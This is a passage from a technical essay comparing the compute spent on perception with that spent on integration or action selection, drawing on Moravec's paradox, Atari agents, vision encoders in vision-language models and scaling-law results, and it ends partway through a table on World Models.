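# The computational cost of perception and of sophisticated behaviour in learning systems

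## What is being compared, and how its cost is counted

Perception is the computation that turns raw sensory input, such as pixels from a camera, into a representation. A representation is an internal code, usually a list of numbers, that records what is there. Integration is the computation that combines representations, memory and goals into coherent action. A system that acts in the world needs both perception and integration. Which of the two requires more computation, and which now limits progress towards general intelligence, meaning machines that can do roughly the range of tasks a person can?

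The best-known answer starts from an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" at checkers or on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People in the field call this Moravec's paradox, though *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay that reprints the passage, objects that nobody has tested it. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) gave the example of two desk-sized chess computers at Carnegie Mellon University that played among the top 100 in the world, but needed someone to type in the moves. The only machines then available for finding and moving the pieces were complex and unreliable.

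Moravec concluded that perception takes most of the compute and that clever behaviour adds little. In 1988 he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and in 1991 he estimated that the rational thought AI programs had so far imitated was about one millionth of the problem, a figure that seems to draw on his comparison of the human retina with computer vision programs. He had seen evidence for this view in the laboratories of the 1970s. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) recalled that a single image filled the memory of a computer running a million instructions per second and took hours to analyse seriously, while programs for inference and game-playing performed at modest human levels on the same machines.

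The opposing view is that perception now takes little computation and that integration is still missing. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives the historical part of the case. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013, once researchers ran deep learning on graphics chips, and people stopped citing vision as an example of the paradox. The early reasoning programs look less impressive in hindsight, because they worked in closed domains with a complete set of rules and failed when the world departed from those rules.

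Neither argument is about compute, so the amount that perception needs has to be counted separately. A task can be hard for engineers because they lack the method or the data, in which case more compute won't help. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, expects plumbing and surgery to be automated later than the abstract parts of mathematics. He agrees with Moravec about which tasks are hard, but attributes the gap mainly to the superior algorithms that evolution found for old skills.

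### An agent that plays from the screen

A program that plays an Atari video game by looking at the screen has all the relevant parts, and it is small enough that we can count its computations by hand.

Its core is a neural network, which is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. The weights are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the output. In reinforcement learning, improvement is measured by a reward that the agent collects through trial and error, in this case the game score.

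An Atari frame measures 210 by 160 pixels. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the practice of shrinking it to 84 by 84 and stacking several frames into one input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes the version of the network that became standard in 2015. Its three convolutional layers turn a stack of four greyscale frames into 3,136 numbers. These layers are the encoder, the part of a network that turns raw input into a representation, and the 3,136 numbers are the representation.

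The rest is the policy, the part that maps a representation to an action. It consists of a layer of 512 units and an output layer that estimates the future score for each possible joystick action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, except when it moves at random to explore. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements the whole network in a page of code.

The two kinds of layer use their weights differently, which affects how their computation is counted. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and uses the same weights at every position. A dense layer, like the one with 512 units, has a separate weight for every pairing of an input with a unit, and uses each weight once.

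### Four costs

People use "cost" for four different quantities, often without saying which they mean. The number of parameters measures the size of the network. FLOP per step measures the arithmetic needed to run the network once, where one FLOP is a single operation on real numbers. Multiplying by a weight and adding the result therefore counts as two FLOP. Total training FLOP measures the arithmetic for the whole of training. Samples of experience are the steps of play the agent needs before it performs well.

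For the Atari network with six possible actions, and leaving out some negligible terms, the counts are as follows.

| Layer | Parameters | FLOP per step |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8,192 | 6.6 million |
| Second convolution | 32,768 | 5.3 million |
| Third convolution | 36,864 | 3.6 million |
| Dense layer, 512 units | 1,605,632 | 3.2 million |
| Output layer | 3,072 | 0.006 million |

The encoder holds about 5% of the parameters but does about 83% of the arithmetic, because it reuses its weights. The first convolution applies its weights at 400 positions on every screen, while the dense layer applies its weights once. The share attributed to perception therefore depends on whether one counts parameters or arithmetic.

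Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, found the same mismatch between parameter count and FLOP in a different network. In one set of experiments they varied the depth of the convolutional part and left the final dense layer unchanged. They did not count that layer, which would have held between 16% and 90% of the parameters, depending on the depth, but at most 2% of the FLOP. They suggest that FLOP per run may be the better measure of size when networks differ a lot in how often they reuse a weight.

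Computation is simpler to count for language models, because most of their weights work like those of a dense layer. They read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a model that uses all N of its parameters for every token takes about 2N FLOP per token, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. Training takes three times as much computation, or about 6N FLOP per token and 6ND for D tokens. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives this from the fact that each matrix multiplication in the forward pass (the ordinary run from input to output) requires two more of the same size in the backward pass. One computes how to change the weights, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. A model with 10 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to process a token, and about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to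 train on 200 billion tokens.

The rules go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which dropped a term for the computation used to look back over earlier text. That term is small for short texts, and *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that it dominates a large model's training only beyond about 64,000 tokens of context. The rules also need adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks and so use far fewer parameters per token than they store.

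In reinforcement learning, the multiplier varies because algorithms differ in how often they reuse the same experience. Hilton and colleagues counted two forward passes and one backward pass per step of play for their agents in the battle game Dota 2, equivalent to four forward passes. For Procgen, a set of simpler video games, they used another algorithm with nine forward and seven backward passes per step, equivalent to 23 forward passes. Fifty million steps with the Atari network above would take about 4 × 10^15 FLOP at the lower rate and 2 × 10^16 at the higher.

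Gathering experience also takes compute, because the game has to be run. Hilton and colleagues write the total compute as proportional to (N + Nₑ)E, where N is the model's size, E is the number of steps, and Nₑ is the size of a model that would use as much compute per step as the game does. Using a model that needs much less compute per step than its environment is therefore usually inefficient, at least when training starts from scratch.

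Using less compute per training pass can also mean using more in total. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, reports on Atari agents whose encoder kept its random starting weights while only the later layers learned. All five Pong agents eventually played well, scoring between +16 and +20 out of a possible 21, but to draw level with their opponent on average (a score of zero), they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent that also trained its encoder. Skipping the backward pass through the encoder can at best cut the compute for a training pass to a third, so with about nine times as many passes, the total still roughly triples.

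### The largest share and the bottleneck

Suppose a game-playing agent's encoder uses 80 units of compute per step and its policy uses 20. The encoder reads the screen correctly 98% of the time. When it does, the policy chooses a good action 60% of the time. If a good action requires a correct reading, the agent chooses one on about 59% of steps (0.98 × 0.60).

Now suppose we add 20 more units of compute. Adding them to the encoder raises its accuracy to 99% and the agent's success rate to 59.4%, and even a perfect encoder would bring the agent only to 60%. Adding them to the policy raises the policy's success rate to 75% and the agent's to 73.5%. The policy is the bottleneck, the stage where an extra unit of compute or skill would improve the whole system most, even though the encoder uses four fifths of the compute.

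The numbers are invented, and real errors rarely multiply so neatly, but they illustrate how both positions on Moravec's question can be true. Perception could take most of the arithmetic while integration limits what the system can do. Moravec's "one millionth" is about shares of the computation, while the reply that vision has had its breakthrough is about which part is the bottleneck. The bottleneck can also move to the encoder without any change in the encoder itself. Once the policy is right 99% of the time, the encoder's 2% error rate becomes the larger problem.

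### Where perception stops

All of these shares depend on where the encoder is taken to end, and the network has no marked boundary. Norton ends the encoder after the last convolution. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) ends it one layer later, after the 512 units, and treats everything up to that point as recognition of the image. Both choices are sensible, but on the standard network the later endpoint raises the encoder's share of the parameters from 5% to 99.8%.

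Memory also makes it harder to separate perception from behaviour. A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, which is one reason to give the network a stack of four frames. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) mentions an alternative, a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. Stacking frames makes recent history part of the image, while a recurrent network keeps it in memory, though the information is much the same.

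Newer agents have parts with clearer names, but it is still hard to separate perception from behaviour. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) attached a ready-made vision encoder, which turns each frame into 256 tokens, to a separate network that produces 16 actions at a time. The action network uses the image tokens repeatedly, so picking out the relevant patch of the screen could count as seeing or deciding. In *From Watching to Playing*, Tong and Cui (2026) divided their agent into three modules: an observer that detects and tracks objects, a predictor that models how they move, and a controller that tries out sequences of actions on the predictor. Following an object from frame to frame counts as observation in this agent only because the designers put it in the observer.

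In practice, researchers separate perception from behaviour by experiment, in several ways. The most direct is to give the system structured facts instead of pixels and see how much easier the task becomes. Moravec's chess computers, whose moves were typed in, were an early case. Atari games allow the same method because the console's memory holds the true state of the game in 1,024 bits, compared with about 235,000 for a raw frame. The method may give the system too much help, because a list of facts reveals things that the screen hides, and whoever compiled it has already decided which facts matter.

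Another way is to freeze the encoder and train only what comes after it. If the agent still learns well, the representation was good enough. If it doesn't, the conclusion is less certain, as Norton found. Pong's bright, mostly unchanging background pushed the frozen encoder's output far from zero, and most units in the next layer stopped responding. Subtracting the average screen from every frame let agents that had failed to reach a score of 18 in 50 million steps reach it within 5 million, about as fast as agents with a trained encoder on ordinary screens. Much of the delay therefore came from the numerical offset and was poor evidence of how hard Pong is to see. In Breakout, the same correction left a large gap between frozen and trained encoders, so the offset does not fully explain the difference there.

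Researchers can also shrink or enlarge one part while holding the other fixed, as Hilton and colleagues did with their convolutional layers, and measure how performance changes. This comes closest to measuring a bottleneck, if they retune the training for each size. Or they can replace one part, for instance by putting a better encoder under the same policy. But the policy has usually been trained on the old encoder's output, so it needs retraining, and some of the gain or loss may come from the retraining.

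The last method is to classify each of a system's failures as an error of perception or of integration. It needs no new training run and works on systems whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. It also relies most on judgement, because the two kinds of error can look the same from the outside. When an agent lets the ball past, the encoder may have failed to detect the ball, or the policy may have misjudged a ball that was clearly represented.

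## Turning raw input into a usable representation

The Atari agent's encoder has about 78,000 parameters and only has to process a small game screen. Vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, have to process photographs, scanned documents and video. Their encoders are typically several thousand times larger, and most are vision transformers.

### From pixels to features

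*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the type of network behind language models, to images with as few changes as possible. The network first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 256 pixels. One matrix multiplication turns those 768 numbers into a token, which in the "Large" version of the network is a list of 1,024 numbers. The network then adds a learned list of numbers for the patch's position, because the token doesn't otherwise record where the patch was in the image.

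The network then processes the tokens as it would process words, passing them through a stack of layers (24 in the Large version). In each layer, self-attention compares every token with every other and adds to each a weighted mixture of what the others contain, so the token for a patch of fur can receive information about the ear beside it. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. The last layer still outputs 196 tokens, one per patch, but each now describes its patch using information from the whole image, and together they form the representation.

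The cost follows from the sizes of the matrices. Call the width of a token D and the number of patches n. Self-attention uses four matrices of D × D weights, and the two-layer network widens each token to 4D numbers and narrows it again, which takes another 8D² weights. A layer therefore has 12D² weights and spends 24D² FLOP per token. Comparing a token with all n tokens takes 2nD FLOP, and mixing in their contents takes another 2nD. For L layers and the whole image,

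FLOP per image ≈ L × (24nD² + 4n²D).

With L = 24, D = 1,024 and n = 196, the total is about 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, which is the usual two FLOP per parameter per token.

### Resolution and frame rate

The second term grows with the square of the number of patches, so it matters more as images get larger. Here is the formula applied to the Large network with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a common choice in vision-language models.

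| Image side, pixels | Patches | FLOP per image | Share spent comparing and mixing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 256 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 4% |
| 336 | 576 | 3.8 × 10^11 | 9% |
| 448 | 1,024 | 7.2 × 10^11 | 14% |
| 896 | 4,096 | 4.1 × 10^12 | 40% |
| 1,792 | 16,384 | 3.6 × 10^13 | 73% |

From the first row to the last, the number of pixels rises 64-fold and the cost about 225-fold.

If a video encoder processes each frame separately, the compute it needs is proportional to the frame rate. At 336 pixels, processing one frame per second takes 3.8 × 10^11 FLOP each second, and processing 30 takes 1.1 × 10^13. If the encoder compares patches across frames, which it must do to represent motion, compute rises faster than the frame rate. Sixteen frames of 224 pixels make 4,096 patches, so encoding them together takes as much compute as encoding one image of 896 pixels, or 4.1 × 10^12 FLOP. Encoding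 them one by one takes 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP.

Designers can avoid comparing every patch with every other, which takes computation that grows with the square of the number of patches. In the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, all but four of the 32 layers compare patches only within small windows, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a Korean model that uses the same encoder. Each of the encoder's patches also spans two frames of video, which halves the number of tokens.

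### Returns to larger encoders

A larger encoder needs more training data before it outperforms a smaller one. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the Large network (307 million parameters) did worse than the Base one (86 million). With 14 million images the two performed about equally, and the Large network showed its full advantage only with 303 million. On that set, a Huge network of 632 million parameters, which also used finer patches, reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet against 87.76% for Large, but took nearly four times as much processor time to train.

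In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) trained a model about 35 times larger. They froze the encoder, trained a one-layer classifier on its features, and reached 89.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a quarter of a percentage point above a predecessor with 4 billion parameters. ImageNet is a poor measure at accuracies this high because some of its labels are wrong.

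Tasks that depend on fine detail still show larger gains. *DINOv3* (Siméoni et al., 2025) trained an encoder with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Its predecessor, DINOv2, had 1.1 billion parameters and learned from 142 million images (a figure also given in *EA-Swin*, 2026). DINOv3's features scored about one point higher on ImageNet and about six points higher at labelling every pixel of a scene. For video, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran et al., 2025) trained encoders on more than a million hours of footage to predict the representation of hidden parts of a clip. Growing the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 1.5 points.

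Better recognition may not give a language model more useful information. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compares encoders of one family in the same vision-language set-up. Increasing the encoder's size from 119 to 212 million parameters raised the overall score from 53.4 to 55.8, but increasing it to 475 million brought no further gain. With larger images, the biggest encoder did slightly worse than the middle one. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders attached to the same language model, and the small and large versions of DINOv2 both average 36.3. Both also score only about 8 out of 100 on questions about scanned documents, so extra size did little for a representation that left out the documents' text.

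*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether training a vision encoder separately first improves a combined vision-language model. They trained a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder with between 1.4 × 10^21 and 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP, then trained each version further with a language model, in the same way each time. The extra compute raised the encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4%. But the combined model scored highest on questions about images when its encoder had the shortest separate training, and an encoder that started from random weights did just as well. All of their encoders learned from the same pool of images as the combined model, so an encoder already trained on other data might still help.

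### Predicting pixels and predicting words

Do images demand more training than language? Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, put the two on one scale by training transformers to predict images and video one token at a time and comparing them with language models. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels every colour value was a token, which makes 3,072 per image. They measured the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. In every domain a scaling law of the same form fitted it:

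L = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the model's size or its training compute, x₀ and α are fitted constants, and L∞ is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove because the data are partly random. For language, L∞ was not yet distinguishable from zero. With compute as x, the exponent α was 0.10 for 32-by-32 images and 0.048 for language.

The often-cited factor of 20 comes from a second set of fits, which give the best model size for each compute budget. Hilton and colleagues interpret these fits as showing that images of 32 by 32 pixels need around 20 times as much training as language at the same model size. With C in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each), the best size is (C / (3.3 × 10^-13))^0.73 parameters for language and (C / (1.6 × 10^-13))^0.65 for these images. A model with one billion parameters therefore needs 0.7 petaflop-days of training on text or 11 on images, a ratio of 16.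 At ten billion parameters, the ratio is 24. By the 6ND rule, the one-billion-parameter model would train on about 10 billion tokens of text or about 53 million images.

The ratio of 20 between images and language doesn't apply to seeing in general, because the image models had to predict every colour value, and hardly any task requires that. For pictures of 64 by 64 pixels that Henighan and colleagues first compressed into 256 codes, their fits imply a ratio nearer 10. The exponents are also uncertain. Hilton and colleagues point out that a later, more careful measurement for language gave about 0.50 instead of 0.73, which would change the ratio at every size.

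The image fits show that the compute required rises steeply with the detail a model has to capture. To come within one nat (about 1.4 bits) per image of a perfect model, the extrapolated compute is 1,900 petaflop-days for pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, 1.7 × 10^10 for 16 by 16, and 2.7 × 10^26 for 32 by 32. Henighan and colleagues do not expect practical tasks to need a near-perfect model. But when they retrained their image models to classify ImageNet pictures, classification kept improving with model size even after the loss on pixels had nearly levelled off. Some of the information that matters for recognition therefore seems to lie in the last bits a model captures, which take the most compute.

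### The encoder's share of a vision-language model

The encoder is usually a small part of current open models. The sizes below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) and *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026). The count for Gemma 4 E2B excludes its additional lookup tables, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model.

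| Model | Encoder parameters | Language-model parameters | Encoder relative to language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 150 million | 2.3 billion | 7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 300 million | 8 billion | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Molmo2-8B | 400 million | 8 billion | 5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | none (a 35-million projection) | 12 billion | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 550 million | 26 billion, 3.8 billion active | 2%, or 14% of active |
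| Gemma 3 27B | 417 million | 27 billion | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 550 million | 31 billion | 2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 6 billion | 32 billion | 19% |

The encoder's share of training compute can be smaller still. SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder, was trained on 40 billion image-text pairs, which Brown and colleagues convert to 10 trillion image tokens. For a version with 0.4 billion parameters, the 6ND rule gives about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, excluding the part of the network that processes the captions. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pretraining Kimi K2.5, a large open model, took about 10^25 FLOP. At those figures, training the encoder takes about 1/400 as much compute as pretraining the large model.

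The compute used at inference depends on the size of each model and the number of tokens it processes. For an image of 576 tokens, an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters uses 2 × 0.4 × 10^9 × 576, or about 4.6 × 10^11 FLOP. A language model with 70 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^13 FLOP to process the same tokens, which is 175 times as much. The encoder therefore accounts for 0.6% of the compute used to process the image.

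In other designs, the encoder can use more computation than the language model. The encoder of Gemma 3 processes 4,096 patches per image, then averages them down to 256 tokens for the language model, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. The encoder has 27 layers and a width of 1,152, so encoding an image takes about 5.5 × 10^12 FLOP. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 then uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP to process the 256 tokens, so the encoder accounts for nearly three quarters of the computation. The encoder's share falls to a little over a quarter in the 27-billion-parameter version, which uses the same encoder, for the same image.

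In the 70-billion example, perception takes practically all the computation used to look at a picture if the language model's reading counts as perception, and less than a hundredth if it doesn't. One way to decide is to look at where in the network the image tokens still change. Brown and colleagues found that in a model without an encoder, the language model kept reworking the image tokens through blocks 4 to 13 of its 28. When they gave image tokens extra weights of their own in the first eight blocks, the tokens changed mostly there and little afterwards. The early blocks can therefore do an encoder's work, and it is fair to call that work perception when they do.

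The later blocks do as much arithmetic on each image token as the earlier ones, but they hardly change it. This computation keeps the image available for the model to use when it processes the words of the question and the answer. It does not build a representation or, for the most part, combine one with other information. Experiments can measure how much of this computation a system can avoid.

### Fewer image tokens or a larger language model

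Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, measured it. Halving the number of image tokens saves about as much computation as halving the language model, so they asked which of the two hurts less. They took a fixed encoder that produces 576 tokens, compressed its output to 144, 64, 36, 16, 4 or 1, and trained combined models with language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The average error on nine sets of questions about images followed the formula

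error = (A / N^α) × (B / V^β) + D

where N is the size of the language model, V is the number of image tokens, and A, B and D are constants. The fit gave α = 0.077 and β = 0.015, and it predicted the error of a 14-billion-parameter model to within 2%. Doubling the language model cuts the reducible part of the error by about 5%. Doubling the image tokens cuts it by about 1%.

The best trade-off follows from the two exponents. If the question has Q tokens of text, the compute required is proportional to N(Q + V). For a fixed amount of compute, the error is lowest at V = βQ / (α − β). If the system has processed the question in advance, Q is zero, and the best choice is a single image token, the minimum, with the largest language model the available compute allows. With 50 tokens of text, the formula gives 12 image tokens, and Li and colleagues report about 16, the nearest number they had tried.

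Reading text in images is the exception. On two sets of questions about documents and signs, the order of the exponents was reversed, with α = 0.029 and β = 0.048. When β exceeds α, it is worth using a smaller language model to process more image tokens, whatever the length of the question. The paper's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter language model show the same contrast. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, the model scored 62.0 with all 576 tokens, 53.5 with one and 37.7 with none. The single token, which the compressor had fitted to the question, kept about two thirds of the improvement from all 576. On TextVQA, where the answer depends on writing in the image, it kept less than a third.

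Repeating the same four tokens several times gave the language model more computation but no more information, and it did not improve the results. So the benefit of extra tokens comes from the detail they carry. The size of the effect also depends on how good the compression is. Refitting with another compression method gave a β of 0.041, and the language model's advantage shrank from fivefold to about twofold.

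Li and colleagues left the encoder's compute out of their totals because it was the same in every run. Including it would change each component's share of the total but not which combination is best. With one image token, a 7-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP to process the image, while the encoder uses 3.8 × 10^11 FLOP to produce that token. In the arrangement they recommend for everyday images, the encoder accounts for over 95% of the compute used on the image.

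### Models without a separate encoder

If the early blocks of a language model can do an encoder's work, the encoder may be unnecessary. To test this, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch. Some models passed image patches through a single matrix multiplication and straight into the main network, while others used a vision encoder first. Loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.0492 without an encoder and 0.0494 with one. Models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes and trained faster.

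Brown and colleagues dispute this. They suspect that the learning rate for the encoder in that study was too low. They also object to the measure, an average of losses on captions, plain text, and documents that mix text with images, in which the text obscures differences in vision. In their own experiments, with all parts trained from scratch on the same data, models without an encoder needed about three times the compute to match models with one on questions about images. The gap was widest on questions about text and charts, where models scored 25.2 without an encoder and 38.2 with one.

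An encoder also adds parameters, so Brown and colleagues tried adding the same 0.4 billion parameters to the main network instead. Language scores improved, but the average image score stayed at about 39, compared with 44 with an encoder. When they reserved the added parameters for image tokens, the average rose to 45 with those parameters in the first eight blocks but was 35 with them in the last eight. Image processing therefore benefits from its own computation early in the network, but that computation doesn't have to be in a separate encoder. In at least one exception to their result, a slightly richer way of dividing up the image matched the encoder when images were larger, at 640 pixels a side.

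Chen and colleagues expect the gap to close with scale. At their largest compute budget, models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute as models with a pretrained encoder to reach the same loss on image-related text. This ratio fell as the budget grew, and they project that it will reach one at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. By their fits, models without an encoder will catch up first on science questions with simple diagrams, and much later on screenshots, text in images and captions of natural photographs.

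That projection extends beyond Chen and colleagues' data. Brown and colleagues trained models past the projected crossover, using up to 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, and the models without an encoder still trailed. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models and kept the encoder at a fixed size. They also found that training a small model for unusually long, as Brown and colleagues did, postpones the crossover. Even with these differences, Brown and colleagues' measurements deserve more weight than the projection.

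Chen and colleagues also observed the main network learning to process images, a stage that a pretrained encoder lets the model skip. The loss fell smoothly in models with a pretrained encoder, but in models without one it fell slowly and then dropped sharply. Over the same period, one middle layer's share of attention to image tokens in the models without an encoder rose from 0.22 to 0.65. They suggest that the image tokens were at first too uninformative for the network to use, and so received little of the training signal that would have improved them.

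Developers have released models both with and without encoders. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder and scores 88.4 on questions about infographics, close to the 89.3 scored by the 26-billion-parameter model, which has one. Brown and colleagues note that the lab Thinking Machines released its Inkling model without an encoder, then gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, a 292-million-parameter encoder.

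### A child's visual data and a text corpus

Deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun argues that text alone cannot lead to human-level intelligence, because the visual world supplies so much more information. In talks from 2024 and 2025, he compared a child's visual input with a language model's training data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second. The total is 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million, or about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of some three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. By this estimate, a child takes in as much data through the eyes in four years as the largest models get from nearly all public text.

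The result depends heavily on the data rate assumed for each fibre. In a post early in 2024, LeCun had assumed ten bytes per second, which gave a total of 10^15 bytes. He also used a smaller text corpus for comparison, so the child's total was 50 times larger than the corpus.

The usual reply is that most of those bits are redundant, since one moment looks much like the next. Henighan and colleagues' fits indicate how redundant video is. A raw still image of 64 by 64 pixels takes 98,304 bits. After compression into codes, which loses some detail, about 1,500 bits remain unpredictable even to an ideal model. For a frame of video, where the model can also use earlier frames, the figure is about 360 bits. Text shrinks much less. Their fit for language puts a model with 100 billion parameters at about 2.4 bits per token, a tenth of LeCun's three bytes (24 bits). These factors do not apply directly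 to the optic nerve, because the retina has already compressed its signal, but they suggest that a byte of visual data holds far less new information than a byte of text.

LeCun accepts that vision is more redundant than text but draws the opposite conclusion. A system that learns by predicting missing parts of its input can learn only from regularities, and redundancy consists of regularities. On this view, a system learns how objects persist and move from the very bytes that a compressor removes. The disagreement is over whether text conveys the same regularities more efficiently. One measurement suggests that text doesn't convey all of them. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) found that a token of plain text improves a model's predictions of captions only about 1.3% as much as a token of captioned-image data. The models already had a pretrained encoder,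 so this result concerns connecting pictures with words more than learning to see.

Even if LeCun is right about the data, learning from it may not take much compute. At 30 frames a second, 16,000 hours contain 1.7 billion frames, about as many images as DINOv3 learned from. Training the Large encoder once on all of them at 336 pixels would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming training takes three times as much compute per frame as running the encoder. That is 1/5,000 of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. With a 7-billion-parameter encoder, the total would be roughly half a percent of that estimate.

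## Choosing actions once the input is encoded

In the standard Atari network, the encoder and the policy learn together from the game score, so it is hard to tell how much of the network is needed to choose actions. Some researchers have therefore trained the encoder separately and made the policy as small as they could.

### A policy of 6 to 18 neurons

*Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2018) separates encoding the screen from choosing actions in ten Atari games. The encoder shrinks the screen to 70 by 80 grey pixels and searches a dictionary of image fragments for the one that most resembles it. It subtracts that fragment, sets any negative pixels to zero, and repeats the search on what remains. It stops when little is left or when it has used a fixed maximum number of fragments. The code has one bit for each fragment in the dictionary, set to 1 if the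 fragment was used.

The dictionary starts empty and grows as the agents get further into a game. After each round of training, the system encodes a sample of the screens that the agents have reached. If the existing fragments leave too much of a screen unencoded, the unencoded part becomes a new fragment. In Qbert the first fragment shows the opening screen, and later ones show lit cubes, the player's character and an enemy. Dictionaries usually ended with 30 to 50 fragments, but often passed 100 in games with many small moving objects.

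The policy is a single layer with one neuron for each joystick action, so it has 6 to 18 neurons depending on the game. Each neuron receives the code, the previous outputs of all the neurons and a constant, and the agent takes the action whose neuron responds most strongly. When a new fragment lengthens the code, the new connections start at zero, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change until training adjusts them. With 6 actions and 40 fragments, the policy has 6 × (40 + 6 + 1) = 282 weights. The largest policies had about 3,000 weights, compared with 436,000 to 906,000 in earlier evolved networks that took pixels directly as input.

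Cuccu and colleagues also trained their policies by evolution. In each round the algorithm samples 18 to 42 sets of weights, plays five games with each, and moves its next samples towards the sets that scored best. A hundred rounds took two to three hours on one 32-core machine. To save time, they stopped every game after 200 choices (1,000 frames, or about 17 seconds of play).

The table compares their scores with those of two earlier methods for evolving networks, HyperNEAT and OpenAI's evolution strategies. The human scores, where available, come from *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020).

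| Game | Neurons | Tiny policy | HyperNEAT | OpenAI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 6 | 325 | 3,590 | 1,167 | 1,971 |
| Fishing Derby | 18 | −10 | −49 | −49 | – |
| Frostbite | 18 | 300 | 2,260 | 370 | 4,335 |
| Kangaroo | 18 | 1,200 | 800 | 11,200 | 3,035 |
| Name This Game | 6 | 920 | 6,742 | 4,503 | – |
| Phoenix | 8 | 4,600 | 1,762 | 4,041 | – |
| Qbert | 6 | 1,250 | 695 | 148 | 13,455 |
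| Seaquest | 18 | 320 | 716 | 1,390 | 42,055 |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 830 | 1,251 | 679 | – |
| Time Pilot | 10 | 4,600 | 7,340 | 4,970 | – |

The tiny policy has the best score of the three methods in three games and the worst in five. It scores far below humans in every game with a human score for comparison, though the 17-second limit must account for part of the gap. Cuccu and colleagues attribute the failures in Name This Game and Kangaroo to perception, because the dictionary was too small to encode the many small moving objects properly. They attribute the failures in Demon Attack and Seaquest to the policy, because such small networks struggle to learn those games' complex dynamics. They did not test the two explanations separately.

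Even with an encoder this crude, perception uses at least 800 times as much computation as choosing the action. Comparing the screen with 40 fragments of 5,600 pixels takes about 450,000 operations, and the encoder repeats this comparison for every fragment it adds to the code. Running the 282-weight policy takes 564 FLOP.

### A controller with 867 parameters

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) divided their agent into three parts. A vision network compresses each frame into a short code. A recurrent memory network predicts the next code from the current code, the action taken and its internal state. A controller then turns the code and the memory's state into an action with a single matrix multiplication. They tested the design on a top-down car-racing game and on a level of the shooting game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs.

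| Part | Parameters, car racing | Parameters, Doom |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 4,348,547 | 4,446,915 |
| Memory | 422,368 | 1,678,785 |
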